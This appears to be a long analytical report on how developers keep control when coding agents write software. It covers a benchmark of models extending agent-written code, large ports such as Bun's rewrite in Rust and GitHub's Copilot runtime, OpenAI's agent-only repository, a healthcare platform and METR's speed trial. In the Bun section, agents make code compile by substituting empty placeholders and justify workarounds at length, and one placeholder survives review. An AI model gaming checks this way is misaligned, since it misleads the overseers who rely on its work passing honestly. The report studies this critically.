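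The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the 406 tasks available for all four, the models usually succeeded less often when they built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with longer changes across several files. Claude's success rate on the same benchmark fell by 7.7 points, while GPT-5's rose by 0.8.

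Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, compared with 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. There were only 70 refactoring tasks, though, and GPT-5 did slightly better on them when it started from agent code. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some differences are due to luck. But in the 454 cases where a model succeeded with only one version, that version was the human one 64% of the time, which would be unlikely if the starting code made no difference.

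Subtle changes in how the agent's code checked its inputs or handled errors helped predict the gap. When the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.8 times as high. For example, the original payment code might stop with an error if an order has no tax rate, while the agent's version silently assumes a rate of zero. Both pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error will fail on the agent's version. The usual maintainability metrics did not explain the gap, since the starting code had similar complexity and length whether the human or the agent version led to success.

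But such differences explain only part of the problem. When Patel and colleagues had another model examine individual failures, it traced only about a fifth of them to a difference of this kind. A less worrying explanation for some of the gap is that the human code came from public repositories, so the models may have seen it in training, which would make it easier for them to extend.

In another respect, the experiment may understate how much harder delegation makes later changes. The agents filled in functions whose names, inputs and outputs people had already chosen, so they made few architectural decisions. The payment developer who delegates leaves those decisions to the agent as well, and CodeThread does not measure how much harder that would make the next change.

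Newer models have replaced all four of those tested. They may write code that is easier to extend, but Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code (code whose parts depend heavily on each other), even with detailed prompts. In another study they cite, giving a model an architecture document brought its code closer to the intended design.

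## Case reports of large code migrations

The repository studies cover thousands of mostly small changes and seldom show who decided what. Reports by people who each ran one large project describe those decisions in more detail. Many of these projects are ports, which translate a working program into another programming language. A port can add a million lines in a few days, so the developer cannot keep control by reading the whole diff.

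Bun is a program for running, building and testing JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had agents translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, employs Sumner and sells Claude Fable 5, the model that did much of the work. Sumner used the model before its release. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs on Bun.

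### Settling the design first

In Zig, programmers have to write instructions to release memory that a program no longer needs, and Bun leaked memory or crashed where they had forgotten one or released the same memory twice. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the bugs, because Bun combines two ways of managing memory that few programs mix.

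Sumner made the two largest decisions himself. He chose to port the whole program at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig code, with the same architecture, so that his team could still maintain it, and he was willing to leave tidying until after the release.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Rust also requires code to make clear how long each piece of memory must last, which the Zig code did not state. Agents worked this out for every field of every data structure and recorded it in a second document. Other agents looked for mistakes in both documents, and Sumner read through the result. In a guide based on this and other ports, Anthropic (2026) adds that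 eight agents looked for eight common kinds of failure, which Sumner had chosen by intuition.

Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tried the procedure on three. According to Anthropic's guide, one agent translated them by the rules, another wrote them "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole codebase. Sumner could correct them by changing the rules instead of repairing a finished translation.

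The Zig code formed a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 crates (packages that Rust compiles separately) so that it would compile faster. This left one architectural question open, because crates cannot have circular dependencies and his preparations had not removed all of those in the old code. He had agents work out and record where the affected code should go, and then had agents move it. Sumner set the goal and delegated much of the design, as the payment developer did, and he could not use the test suite to evaluate the result.

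### Supervising 64 agents

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to many agents in a loop. In a typical loop, one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner calls the second step adversarial review. A reviewing agent starts with an empty context window, so it doesn't see the reasoning that led to the code, and it is told to assume the code is wrong. Sumner compares this to having a colleague review a change, because the author wants to see it merged. In one of his examples, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. But the library closes connections a moment later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed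 it again. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent that had only the diff caught the bug.

The reviewers were also Claude, so they may have shared some blind spots with the Claude that wrote the code. Sumner shows three faults they caught but does not estimate how many they missed.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for recurring problems and had Claude change the workflows. The first problem appeared after about two minutes, when agents sharing a copy of the repository ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including each other's. He had the workflow ban these commands, along with slow ones such as running the compiler.

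Later Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, and agents achieved this partly by substituting empty placeholders for the functions that failed. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours. Some tests fill the disk or start 10,000 processes, and instructions were not enough to control these. He had the operating system limit the memory and processing time available to them, but the machine still crashed several times.

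In each case Sumner corrected the process that produced the code and left the code to the agents. In Sheridan's account, a supervisor can likewise reprogram the computer instead of taking manual control. This makes sense when a fault recurs, since one new rule can correct hundreds of files. It does not help with a one-off fault, such as the wholesale rounding in the payment example, unless somebody notices it.

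After the agents had translated every file, none of the code worked yet. Untangling the circular dependencies revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which a workflow grouped by crate and distributed among the 64 agents. The agents next got simple commands to run, and then the test suite. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

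Sumner had made this the condition for merging. The test suite worked well for this because it is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and so does not depend on the language Bun is written in. On Linux it made about 1.39 million checks. The agents did not delete or skip any tests. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried several commands by hand and merged the change.

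He also compared much of the Rust code with the Zig code himself, partly to check that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He could read only a sample, because the merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night.

Before the merge, model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, excluding Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though he says the realistic alternative was not to port Bun at all.

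### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions from the Zig version, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code checked that an operation had returned the expected result. The translation put the operation inside a Rust check that the compiler includes in debug builds but leaves out of release builds. Debug builds therefore still worked, but release builds skipped the operation, and some web projects stopped updating correctly during development.

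Another regression came from a placeholder: an agent had set a memory size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying the value was temporary until a later stage. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The placeholder was still there when Sumner merged the port, although two agents had reviewed every line and the whole test suite had passed.

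Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised the port the day after Sumner published his account. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that had not caught the many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. The question deserves an answer, though Kelley is not a neutral observer. Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind the language, and relations had soured well before the port.

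The tests are good evidence that the Rust version does what the Zig version did in the situations they cover, but not that either version is free of faults. For memory errors, Sumner could also rely on the Rust compiler, which checks all the code and not only the situations the tests cover. However, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", mostly because it exchanges data with libraries written in C and C++, and the compiler cannot guarantee that code in these blocks uses memory correctly. The port could also change Bun's behaviour unnoticed where neither the tests nor the compiler checked it, as happened with the 19 regressions.

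Calling the change "unreviewed" is too strong, given the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading, but almost certainly no person had read all of it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Sumner by listing the steps he took, including the porting guide, the trial run and the tests on several platforms. The list is a fair reply to any suggestion that he was careless, but it does not show that the tests covered enough.

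Kelley also disputes how much credit Rust deserves. On Linux, Bun shrank from 88 to 70 MB. By Sumner's figures, the translation accounted for 6.8 of those 18 MB, and the rest came from later work that Kelley says the team could have done in Zig. They also disagree about fuzzing, or feeding a program large amounts of random input to provoke crashes. Sumner writes that his team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock before the port, whereas Kelley recalls the team saying it was not fuzzing anything. If Kelley is right, some of Bun's later stability may be due to better testing rather than Rust.

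### From the merge to a stable release

Anthropic was among the first to depend on the new version, and Sumner says every release of Claude Code since 17 June has used it. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and he says hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. Willison found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Many people's daily use of Claude Code is better evidence that the new version works than the passing tests are, although Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features.

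The stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features, so the port was not the only reason for the wait. Still, the 11 days cover only the time it took to pass the tests, so a company planning a similar port should expect to need longer before release. By October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 fixes. That version also includes a second port, of a TypeScript type checker, which passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

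Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. This is plausible because the agents preserved the code's structure. The team could therefore keep most of what Naur calls its theory of the program. Having written the original, Sumner could probably also have taken over from the agents in many places.

It is less clear whether the team can keep up with the code agents have added since. Piirainen, a long-time user, complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeatedly missed release dates. He counted about 15,800 commits by Bun's bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude. These numbers do not measure how carefully people review the bot's work, but 15,800 commits a month is more than 500 a day,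 and new features have no Zig original that the team already understands.

### The Copilot runtime, one piece at a time

GitHub worked in the opposite order. Its Copilot runtime is the program that surrounds the language model in GitHub's coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the runtime's port from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust as a project that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. GitHub used its own product, so it has the same interest in a good result as Anthropic.

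GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime one piece at a time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the old and new code worked together through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code compiled from other languages. Once a piece was rewritten in Rust, the remaining TypeScript could call it, so GitHub could release the mixed code while work continued on the next piece. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes.

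| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Order of work | Everything at once | Piece by piece |
| Duration | 11 days until the merge | About 14.5 weeks |
| Pull requests | 1 | 128 |
| Releases during the port | No version containing Rust | Continued throughout |
| Review | Two agents per change, Sumner read a sample | Tests and colleagues |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 before the merge | About $120,000 |

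The gradual port required the connecting code that Sumner wanted to avoid, but it otherwise gave the team more control. Users tried each piece before the next one arrived. If a release had a problem, the team had fewer recent changes to search for the cause. The team could also have stopped halfway and still had a working program, as the payment developer could after any batch of three files.

The port was still too large for people to read in full, and Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Its 128 pull requests averaged 6,250 lines each, and reviewers would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day to keep up. Splitting a port into pieces gives people more chances to object, but it does not by itself ensure that they know what they are approving.

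GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub led the port while teammates connected the new runtime to other products and reviewed the code. Toub, quoted in Downie (2026, *Making the migration affordable*), writes that "primarily" one developer completed the project, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That estimate, like Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year, is an expert's guess, because nobody did the work by hand.

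Toub adds that the rest of the team kept extending the runtime during the port, so the port had to keep up with their changes. Sumner largely avoided this problem by finishing in 11 days.

In a third port, the developer guided the agents more closely. Willison (2026) quotes an account of how a developer of the web browser Ladybird translated part of its JavaScript engine into Rust with Claude Code and Codex. The developer decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, or about 1,800 a day, compared with 92,000 a day for Bun. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because the Ladybird port took place months earlier with older models and Sumner had 64 agents. But at hundreds of prompts per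 25,000 lines, a million lines would require tens of thousands of prompts, which probably rules out this degree of guidance for a program of Bun's size.

### One change in thousands of repositories

A large company may also need to make a similar change in many separate programs, for example when a library they all use is replaced. Spotify built an agent called Honk for such migrations, and it works in the background across thousands of repositories. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026) presented Honk at a software conference in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*.

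Spotify runs the automatic checks separately from the agent. This helps developers keep control, because they can rely more on the check results than on the agent's report that a change works. However, separate checks cannot make up for weak tests, and some of the thousands of repositories will have weak tests.

Mitic and Kelly-Fenton also describe pull requests as a bottleneck. If an agent opens one pull request in each of 2,000 repositories and a person needs 15 minutes to review each, the reviews take 500 hours, however fast the agent is. Control is also divided differently than in the two ports. A central team decides on the change, but the people who know a particular program may be on another team and may never have asked for it. They can bring independent knowledge to the review, unlike the many open-source developers who merge work they gave their own agents. But they may have little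 reason to look closely at a routine change repeated across 2,000 repositories.

Spotify's other response is to make its repositories more alike. If every program is built and tested the same way, one set of instructions and checks can work for all of them. People can then examine the common pattern closely and concentrate on the programs that deviate from it. Standardisation is an architectural decision, and it takes some freedom away from the teams that own the programs.

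### The old program as a specification

In all these migrations, much of the specification existed before the agents started. A request to port Bun leaves far less open than the one-line request about the payment module, because the Zig code determines the behaviour in detail, as well as the structure if the developer wants to keep it. An agent can read the original to find out what a function should do.

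Developers can also compare the outputs of the two programs, as the shop could with its past orders. According to Anthropic's guide, ports also suit agents because agents can translate thousands of files in parallel, and every compiler error or failed test automatically becomes the next task. The work can therefore continue without a person judging each result.

All of this depends on how good the check is. Anthropic recommends running the tests on the original program, where they should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. If the developer in the payment example had broken the rounding in the three wholesale files, every test would still have passed, and she would have learned, before asking an agent to move the rounding, that no test covered it.

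A faithful port would have been safer for the wholesale customers than the refactoring. If agents had translated the forty files one by one, the three unusual ones would have kept their rounding, even if nobody knew why it was there. The refactoring combined forty pieces of code into one, so somebody had to decide which differences mattered. A port avoids many such decisions but also preserves old mistakes. A faulty calculation in Bun's Zig code survived the translation, and users could run into it once the memory limit had become too low.

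Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that in older systems the code no longer describes everything that matters, since other teams may rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. He proposes that a person divide the codebase into zones. Agents may work freely where the code is isolated and well tested. Where quality is mixed, developers first write tests that record what the code currently does. In sensitive areas such as billing and permissions, a person works alongside the agent on every step. Under these rules, the payment developer could not have handed her refactoring to an agent.

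### Ports with a new design

Some ports also change the design. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had agents turn an internal Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. According to Anthropic's guide, he did not keep the old structure, so his rulebook was a design document rather than a list of translations. Agents looked for faults in the design. Krieger then ran the whole migration three times, discarding the first two results and revising the rules after each.

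Few developers could build a system twice just to test its design before cheap agents made this possible. Krieger could learn where his rules had failed from a complete program, instead of having to imagine the result from a plan. He also kept control of the decision, because he could discard everything without losing months of work.

The tool had no test suite that the agents could reuse, so for the final check Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared their behaviour. It later wrote a larger set of tests and ran them on four consecutive nights, fixing what failed. The team will learn whether the new structure is good only as they add features.

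Willison also quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people underrate the Bun port when they dismiss it because the agents had an old program to compare with. In Dix's view, anyone who can build a way to verify the result and direct the AI properly can have it produce highly complex software. But for new software, somebody first has to decide what counts as correct, while Sumner could take that from the old program with little effort. Products that agents build from scratch are a better test of Dix's claim.

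The published cases are also likely to be the successful ones. Anthropic reports that individual developers there ported ten packages of code in a month, but not how many ports they abandoned. According to its guide, the worst outcome is now having to delete the branch and try again. An attempt deleted this way leaves little record, and a company that sells coding agents has no reason to publicise it. The Bun and Copilot ports therefore show that one experienced developer with a strong test suite can direct a change of this size, but they do not show how often such attempts succeed or how a developer who knew the old program less well would have fared.

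## Case reports of codebases written entirely by agents

Unlike the developers who directed the Bun and Copilot ports, a team at OpenAI had no old program to compare its new one with. The team started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned itself from writing code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

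OpenAI sells Codex, so it gains if readers believe agents can maintain software. Lopopolo, whose team built the product, publishes no defect figures, and outsiders cannot inspect the code. But he is open about what his team stopped doing, both in the article and in later talks and interviews.

The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and grew from three engineers to seven. The million lines, which include documentation and internal tools as well as the product, come to roughly 9,000 per working day, so each engineer would have had to read between 1,300 and 3,000 lines a day to see everything once. Like Sumner and Toub, Lopopolo can only guess how long the work would have taken by hand, and he guesses ten times as long. But he told Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half, working through the agent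 was ten times slower than doing the job himself.

### What the team built around the agent

Since the engineers couldn't correct the code themselves, they changed the agent's harness, which is the instructions, tools, automatic checks and feedback around it. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers looked for what it had lacked, then had Codex add the missing document, tool or check to the repository.

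They first put all their guidance into one large instruction file. It took up context window space that the task needed, soon went out of date, and no program could check whether it was still true. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. The larger plans include a log of decisions, similar to the records Cognitect recommends for human newcomers. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searches for descriptions that no longer match the code.

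All this writing is necessary because an agent cannot use information that exists only in a chat thread or in somebody's head, such as the reason for the wholesale rounding.

The team also made it possible for Codex to start its own copy of the app, click through it and read its logs. Given a bug report, Codex can record one video of the bug and another of the app after the fix.

The product's architecture is unusually strict for its size. In *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) told a London audience in April that the first version was a single package and became a mess. By the time of the talk, the team had divided the code into 750 packages, each for one area of the business or one layer of the program. A company would normally wait until it had hundreds of engineers before doing this, but agents can produce as much code as a large company and interfere with each other's work just as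 easily.

### Turning an architectural decision into a check

Each business area in the product has six layers, called Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI (the user interface). Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, so if the UI may call the service layer, the service layer may never call the UI. Anything that all areas need, such as user login, has to come through a single interface called Providers.

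An agent can ignore such a rule if it appears only in an instruction file. Lopopolo's team therefore had Codex write programs that test the code for violations. The payment developer could do the same with her decision that payments must not depend on customer records:

1. She lists the modules that the payment module may use. The customer module is not on the list.
2. An agent working on payments adds a line that imports the customer lookup.
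3. The check reads the import lines of every file in the payment module, finds one that is not on the list, and fails.
4. Its error message explains the repair: the calling code should pass in whatever the payment module needs to know about the customer.
5. The message goes into the agent's prompt. The agent changes the code and runs the check again, and the team can block the merge until it passes.

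The fourth step matters more for agents than for people because the agent gets the instruction when it needs it. OpenAI's team deliberately writes its error messages this way.

This check enforces the developer's decision even if she never reads a diff. But an agent could still leave out the import and query the customer table directly, unless a second rule forbids that. The check would also have passed the faulty rounding, which breaks no dependency rule.

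A check can even make the design worse. Birgitta Böckeler, who specialises in AI-assisted programming at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes in SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026) how she limited the length of functions in one of her own applications. The agent complied by splitting parts of the user interface into ever smaller pieces, until it was passing eight or ten values down through pieces that mostly did not need them. She also learned little from simple checks about how entangled the modules had become. A language model given an expert's instructions on the subject did much better.

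Many of the OpenAI team's rules began as reactions to a failure. Lopopolo's example is an outage that a time limit and a retry on a network request would have prevented. Lopopolo has an agent write a check that requires both on every network request, then update all the existing code to pass it, whereas an engineer would normally fix only that one request.

The code deteriorated despite the rules, because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. When they could no longer keep up, they wrote down their principles and set agents to search for deviations, grade each part of the code and propose small refactorings. Lopopolo writes that a person can review most of these in under a minute, and that they then merge automatically. In a minute, a reviewer can see that a change is small and looks sensible, but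 probably can't find out why a deleted line was there.

Lopopolo says his team does not know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years. Dexter Horthy, founder of a company that sells AI programming tools, is more pessimistic. Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* argues that models do well on limited tasks but struggle with the long-term consequences of architectural decisions. Five months of development can't settle the question, since such consequences may take longer to appear.

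### How human review became optional

At first the engineers paid close attention to the code, because Codex did not yet divide it sensibly. Review fell behind when the third engineer joined, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). Pull requests then waited for a human reader, and the longer they waited, the more often they conflicted with each other.

The engineers used their Fridays to look for comments they kept repeating. They sorted these by the role they had been playing, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer, and wrote them up as documents. For each role they set up a reviewing agent, which compares every change with the relevant document. At first, Codex tried to satisfy every comment, and some changes were never finished. The team then allowed Codex to postpone or reject comments and told the reviewing agents to lean towards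 merging.

By February 2026, human review of pull requests was optional, and agents often merged their own work. That spring Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review now happened after the merge. He reads a sample of the code to find out where the agents are struggling, as the technical head of 500 engineers might. A person still starts each release, and a person has to approve a short trial of the app before it goes out to users, so the phrase "0% human review" in the interview's full title is an overstatement.

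The team thus stopped requiring human review before merging at some point between the third engineer's arrival and February 2026. Lopopolo defends this by arguing that agents can correct faults with little effort, while waiting for people holds up the work, and adds that it would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. But the harm from a fault also depends on what the software does. An agent may need only five minutes to correct a payment module that has charged 10,000 customers twice, but the shop still has to refund them all. The argument is much stronger for a desktop app with internal users and releases that a person approves.

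It would also be hard for the team to go back to reviewing every pull request. Tessl reports that output rose to 70 pull requests per engineer per week with later models. (Tessl gives the starting point as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own article gives it as 3.5 a day, which makes the increase about fourfold.) At half an hour each, reviewing 70 pull requests would take 35 hours of each engineer's week.

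### Whether the product does what it should

Böckeler (2026) replied to OpenAI's article within a week in *Harness Engineering*. She notes that the company has a vested interest in the result and that all the measures it describes protect the internal quality of the code. She found nothing on verifying that the product behaves correctly. This is slightly too harsh, since the agents do operate the app and record videos of their repairs. But an agent that has misunderstood a request will record the wrong behaviour and treat the task as complete.

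Her longer piece, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), describes this as an obvious problem that people avoid discussing. Most people who give agents a lot of freedom write a specification, let the agent write the tests, check that they pass and try the program by hand. She thinks this relies too heavily on tests the agent wrote.

Lopopolo's London talk did not mention her, but it came closest to an answer from OpenAI. A product-minded engineer on his team had written down the product's features, their most important uses, and how to plan a test of each. Every user-visible change now needs such a plan, and a reviewing agent checks that the pull request includes the evidence the plan calls for. Lopopolo says he trusts the output more as a result. This approach addresses behaviour and uses a standard that a person supplied, but it covers only the uses that somebody thought to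 write down.

In July, Böckeler told SE Radio that the problem was still largely unsolved. People could read the tests instead of the code, but someone else's tests are long and tedious. One of her colleagues writes tests so that the inputs and expected outputs stand out. For the payment module, one line might be "wholesale, three items at €0.35, tax €0.12". The colleague in accounting could confirm or correct that line without knowing how to program.

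### A healthcare platform and its faulty monitors

Ferris and Bonilla studied a platform that handles scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helps with note-taking. Claude agents wrote the code, and other Claude agents reviewed it. The platform's untrained operator could not have built it alone and could not realistically have reviewed all its code, whereas OpenAI's engineers could have read theirs if they had taken the time. The study draws on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records.

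She kept control at a few points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. A change had to pass the tests and a review by an agent that had not seen the development conversation. It then went to a private copy of the platform, where she tried it before deciding whether to release it. She also decided which lessons from one session became rules for later ones. The system's structure and file permissions blocked the agents from production data, so this protection did not depend on the agents following instructions.

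Trying out changes worked well for anything she could see on a screen. For the rest she depended on tests, monitors and reviewing agents, and she learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had faults reintroduced to confirm that the matching tests failed. When she confirmed a new problem, an agent fixed it and searched for similar ones elsewhere. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her accumulated checks with four public sources of security guidance and rules, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. However, the models may have known these documents from training, and a check can address an item and still not work.

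Some of her monitoring did not work. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if 16 of 20 checks passed and the other four never started, it would show 100%. In the most serious case, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted repairs, which disrupted the practice's operations.

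These faults were in the software that supervised the application, so reading the application's code would not necessarily have exposed them. OpenAI's agents likewise write the checks on their own work and the settings that determine when those checks run. If a check has never failed, the agents may be following the rule, or the check may be broken.

The study cannot show how well her method works in general. It covers one operator, who may have described a system she helped to design too favorably, and it has no comparison project. It also does not report how many faults the reviewing agents caught or missed. Like Bun's reviewers, they may have tended to overlook the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. The reported failures are more convincing, because the operator had little reason to invent them and the researchers checked her account against the records where they could.

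### The parts of control that remain

| Part of control | OpenAI's team | Healthcare operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the design | Sets boundaries and principles, leaves the rest to agents | Approves each approach, with advice from models |
| Checking the change | Samples code after merging, approves releases | Tries out each change, relies on agents for what she can't see |
| Understanding the code | Knows the overall structure, often not the current state | Knows what the visible parts do |
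| Being able to take over | Probably, after studying the code | No |

OpenAI's engineers kept the most control over design, especially the hardest decisions. Lopopolo says he spends most of his time with the agents on the most difficult refactorings and interrupts them most often there, especially when nobody yet knows what the interfaces should be. So even a team that has given up writing code guides its agents through the kind of work that the payment developer delegated in one sentence. For ordinary tasks, Lopopolo doesn't ask for a plan because he would rarely read it, and approving an unread plan can commit the agent to instructions that nobody wanted. He advises either reviewing a plan line by line or doing without one.

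They gave up much more of their understanding. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. A teammate once replaced the connection through which Codex operated the app, and Lopopolo used the new one for about three weeks without knowing. Nothing broke. Engineers in any large company are unaware of most changes, but this team had about seven people, and it now meets for 45 minutes every day so members can tell each other what has changed. According to Tessl, new engineers made the team faster within two weeks because the harness already contained their colleagues' judgement. They could evidently direct changes before they had time to learn much of a million lines of code, so their early output is little evidence of whether they held what Naur calls the theory of the program.

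Nobody has tested whether the OpenAI team could take over from Codex, because the team's own rule forbids it. The engineers can program, and short files with a uniform structure would help them, so they could probably repair one package by hand. The healthcare operator never had that ability. She can refuse a change or keep it out of production, but if her agents cannot repair a fault, she has to find a programmer, who would be starting with code that perhaps no person has ever read.

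## Controlled experiments on speed

Lopopolo, Sumner and Toub could only guess how long their projects would have taken without agents. In a controlled experiment, researchers can measure the effect of AI by choosing at random who may use it, or for which tasks, and comparing the times. With enough tasks, those done with AI will be about as hard as those done without it, so a large difference in time is probably due to the AI.

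*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments in which AI sped developers up by 56% and 21%. But these experiments used artificial tasks. In the first, developers wrote a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work and similar to code that appears often in models' training data. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know how much AI helps with real work.

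### METR's trial of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks of up to two hours, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task, so nobody could define easier tasks for the AI.

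When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

METR calculated the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a positive result means that developers were slower with AI. Over 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, the result was +19%. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from +2% to +39%. AI may therefore have made hardly any difference, or it may have made tasks take more than a third longer. A plain comparison of the averages gives 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR corrected for this.

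Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers expected too much of AI.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- AI did worse in large and complex codebases.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, like the reason for the wholesale rounding in the payment example.

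The trial was too small to test each cause separately, so this list is only suggestive, but it fits the break-even rule. An expert in a familiar codebase can do a task quickly by hand, so delegating it saves less time, and unreliable output adds time for review and correction. Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation, because the developers who had used Cursor before, fewer than half of the group, were slowed down about as much as the others.

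The projects also had high standards, and another developer usually reviewed each change before it was merged. The trial therefore measured AI use by people who checked the results carefully. Someone who merged the AI's code unread would probably have finished sooner. With the models of early 2025, these experts spent more time prompting, waiting and checking than they saved on writing code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might do so even for experts.

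### Feeling faster

The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, but they did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts overestimated the benefit even more, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

These developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be perfect). The developers also reported the actual times themselves, task by task. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, which they could not observe directly because nobody did the same task both ways.

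Since AI was optional, a developer who knew when it would slow her down could have avoided most of the loss by not using it. Yet in the recordings that METR analysed, developers used AI for about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Some said they had used it more than usual because of the experiment, but AI slowed them down about as much as it did the others. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. A developer may reasonably accept slower work because it is easier, but she cannot weigh the lost time against the saved effort if she believes AI is also saving her time.

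One participant maintains a program of about a million lines that imitates a web browser, and worked on 19 tasks over a month of weekends. With AI, a task forecast to take 30 minutes took more than four hours, and writing a batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. The agent ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, so the participant had to keep checking its work and refining the prompt, whereas without AI they just wrote the code. But trying to get the agent to do everything with as little help as possible turned repetitive work into a game, which was more engaging than writing dozens of similar tests by hand.

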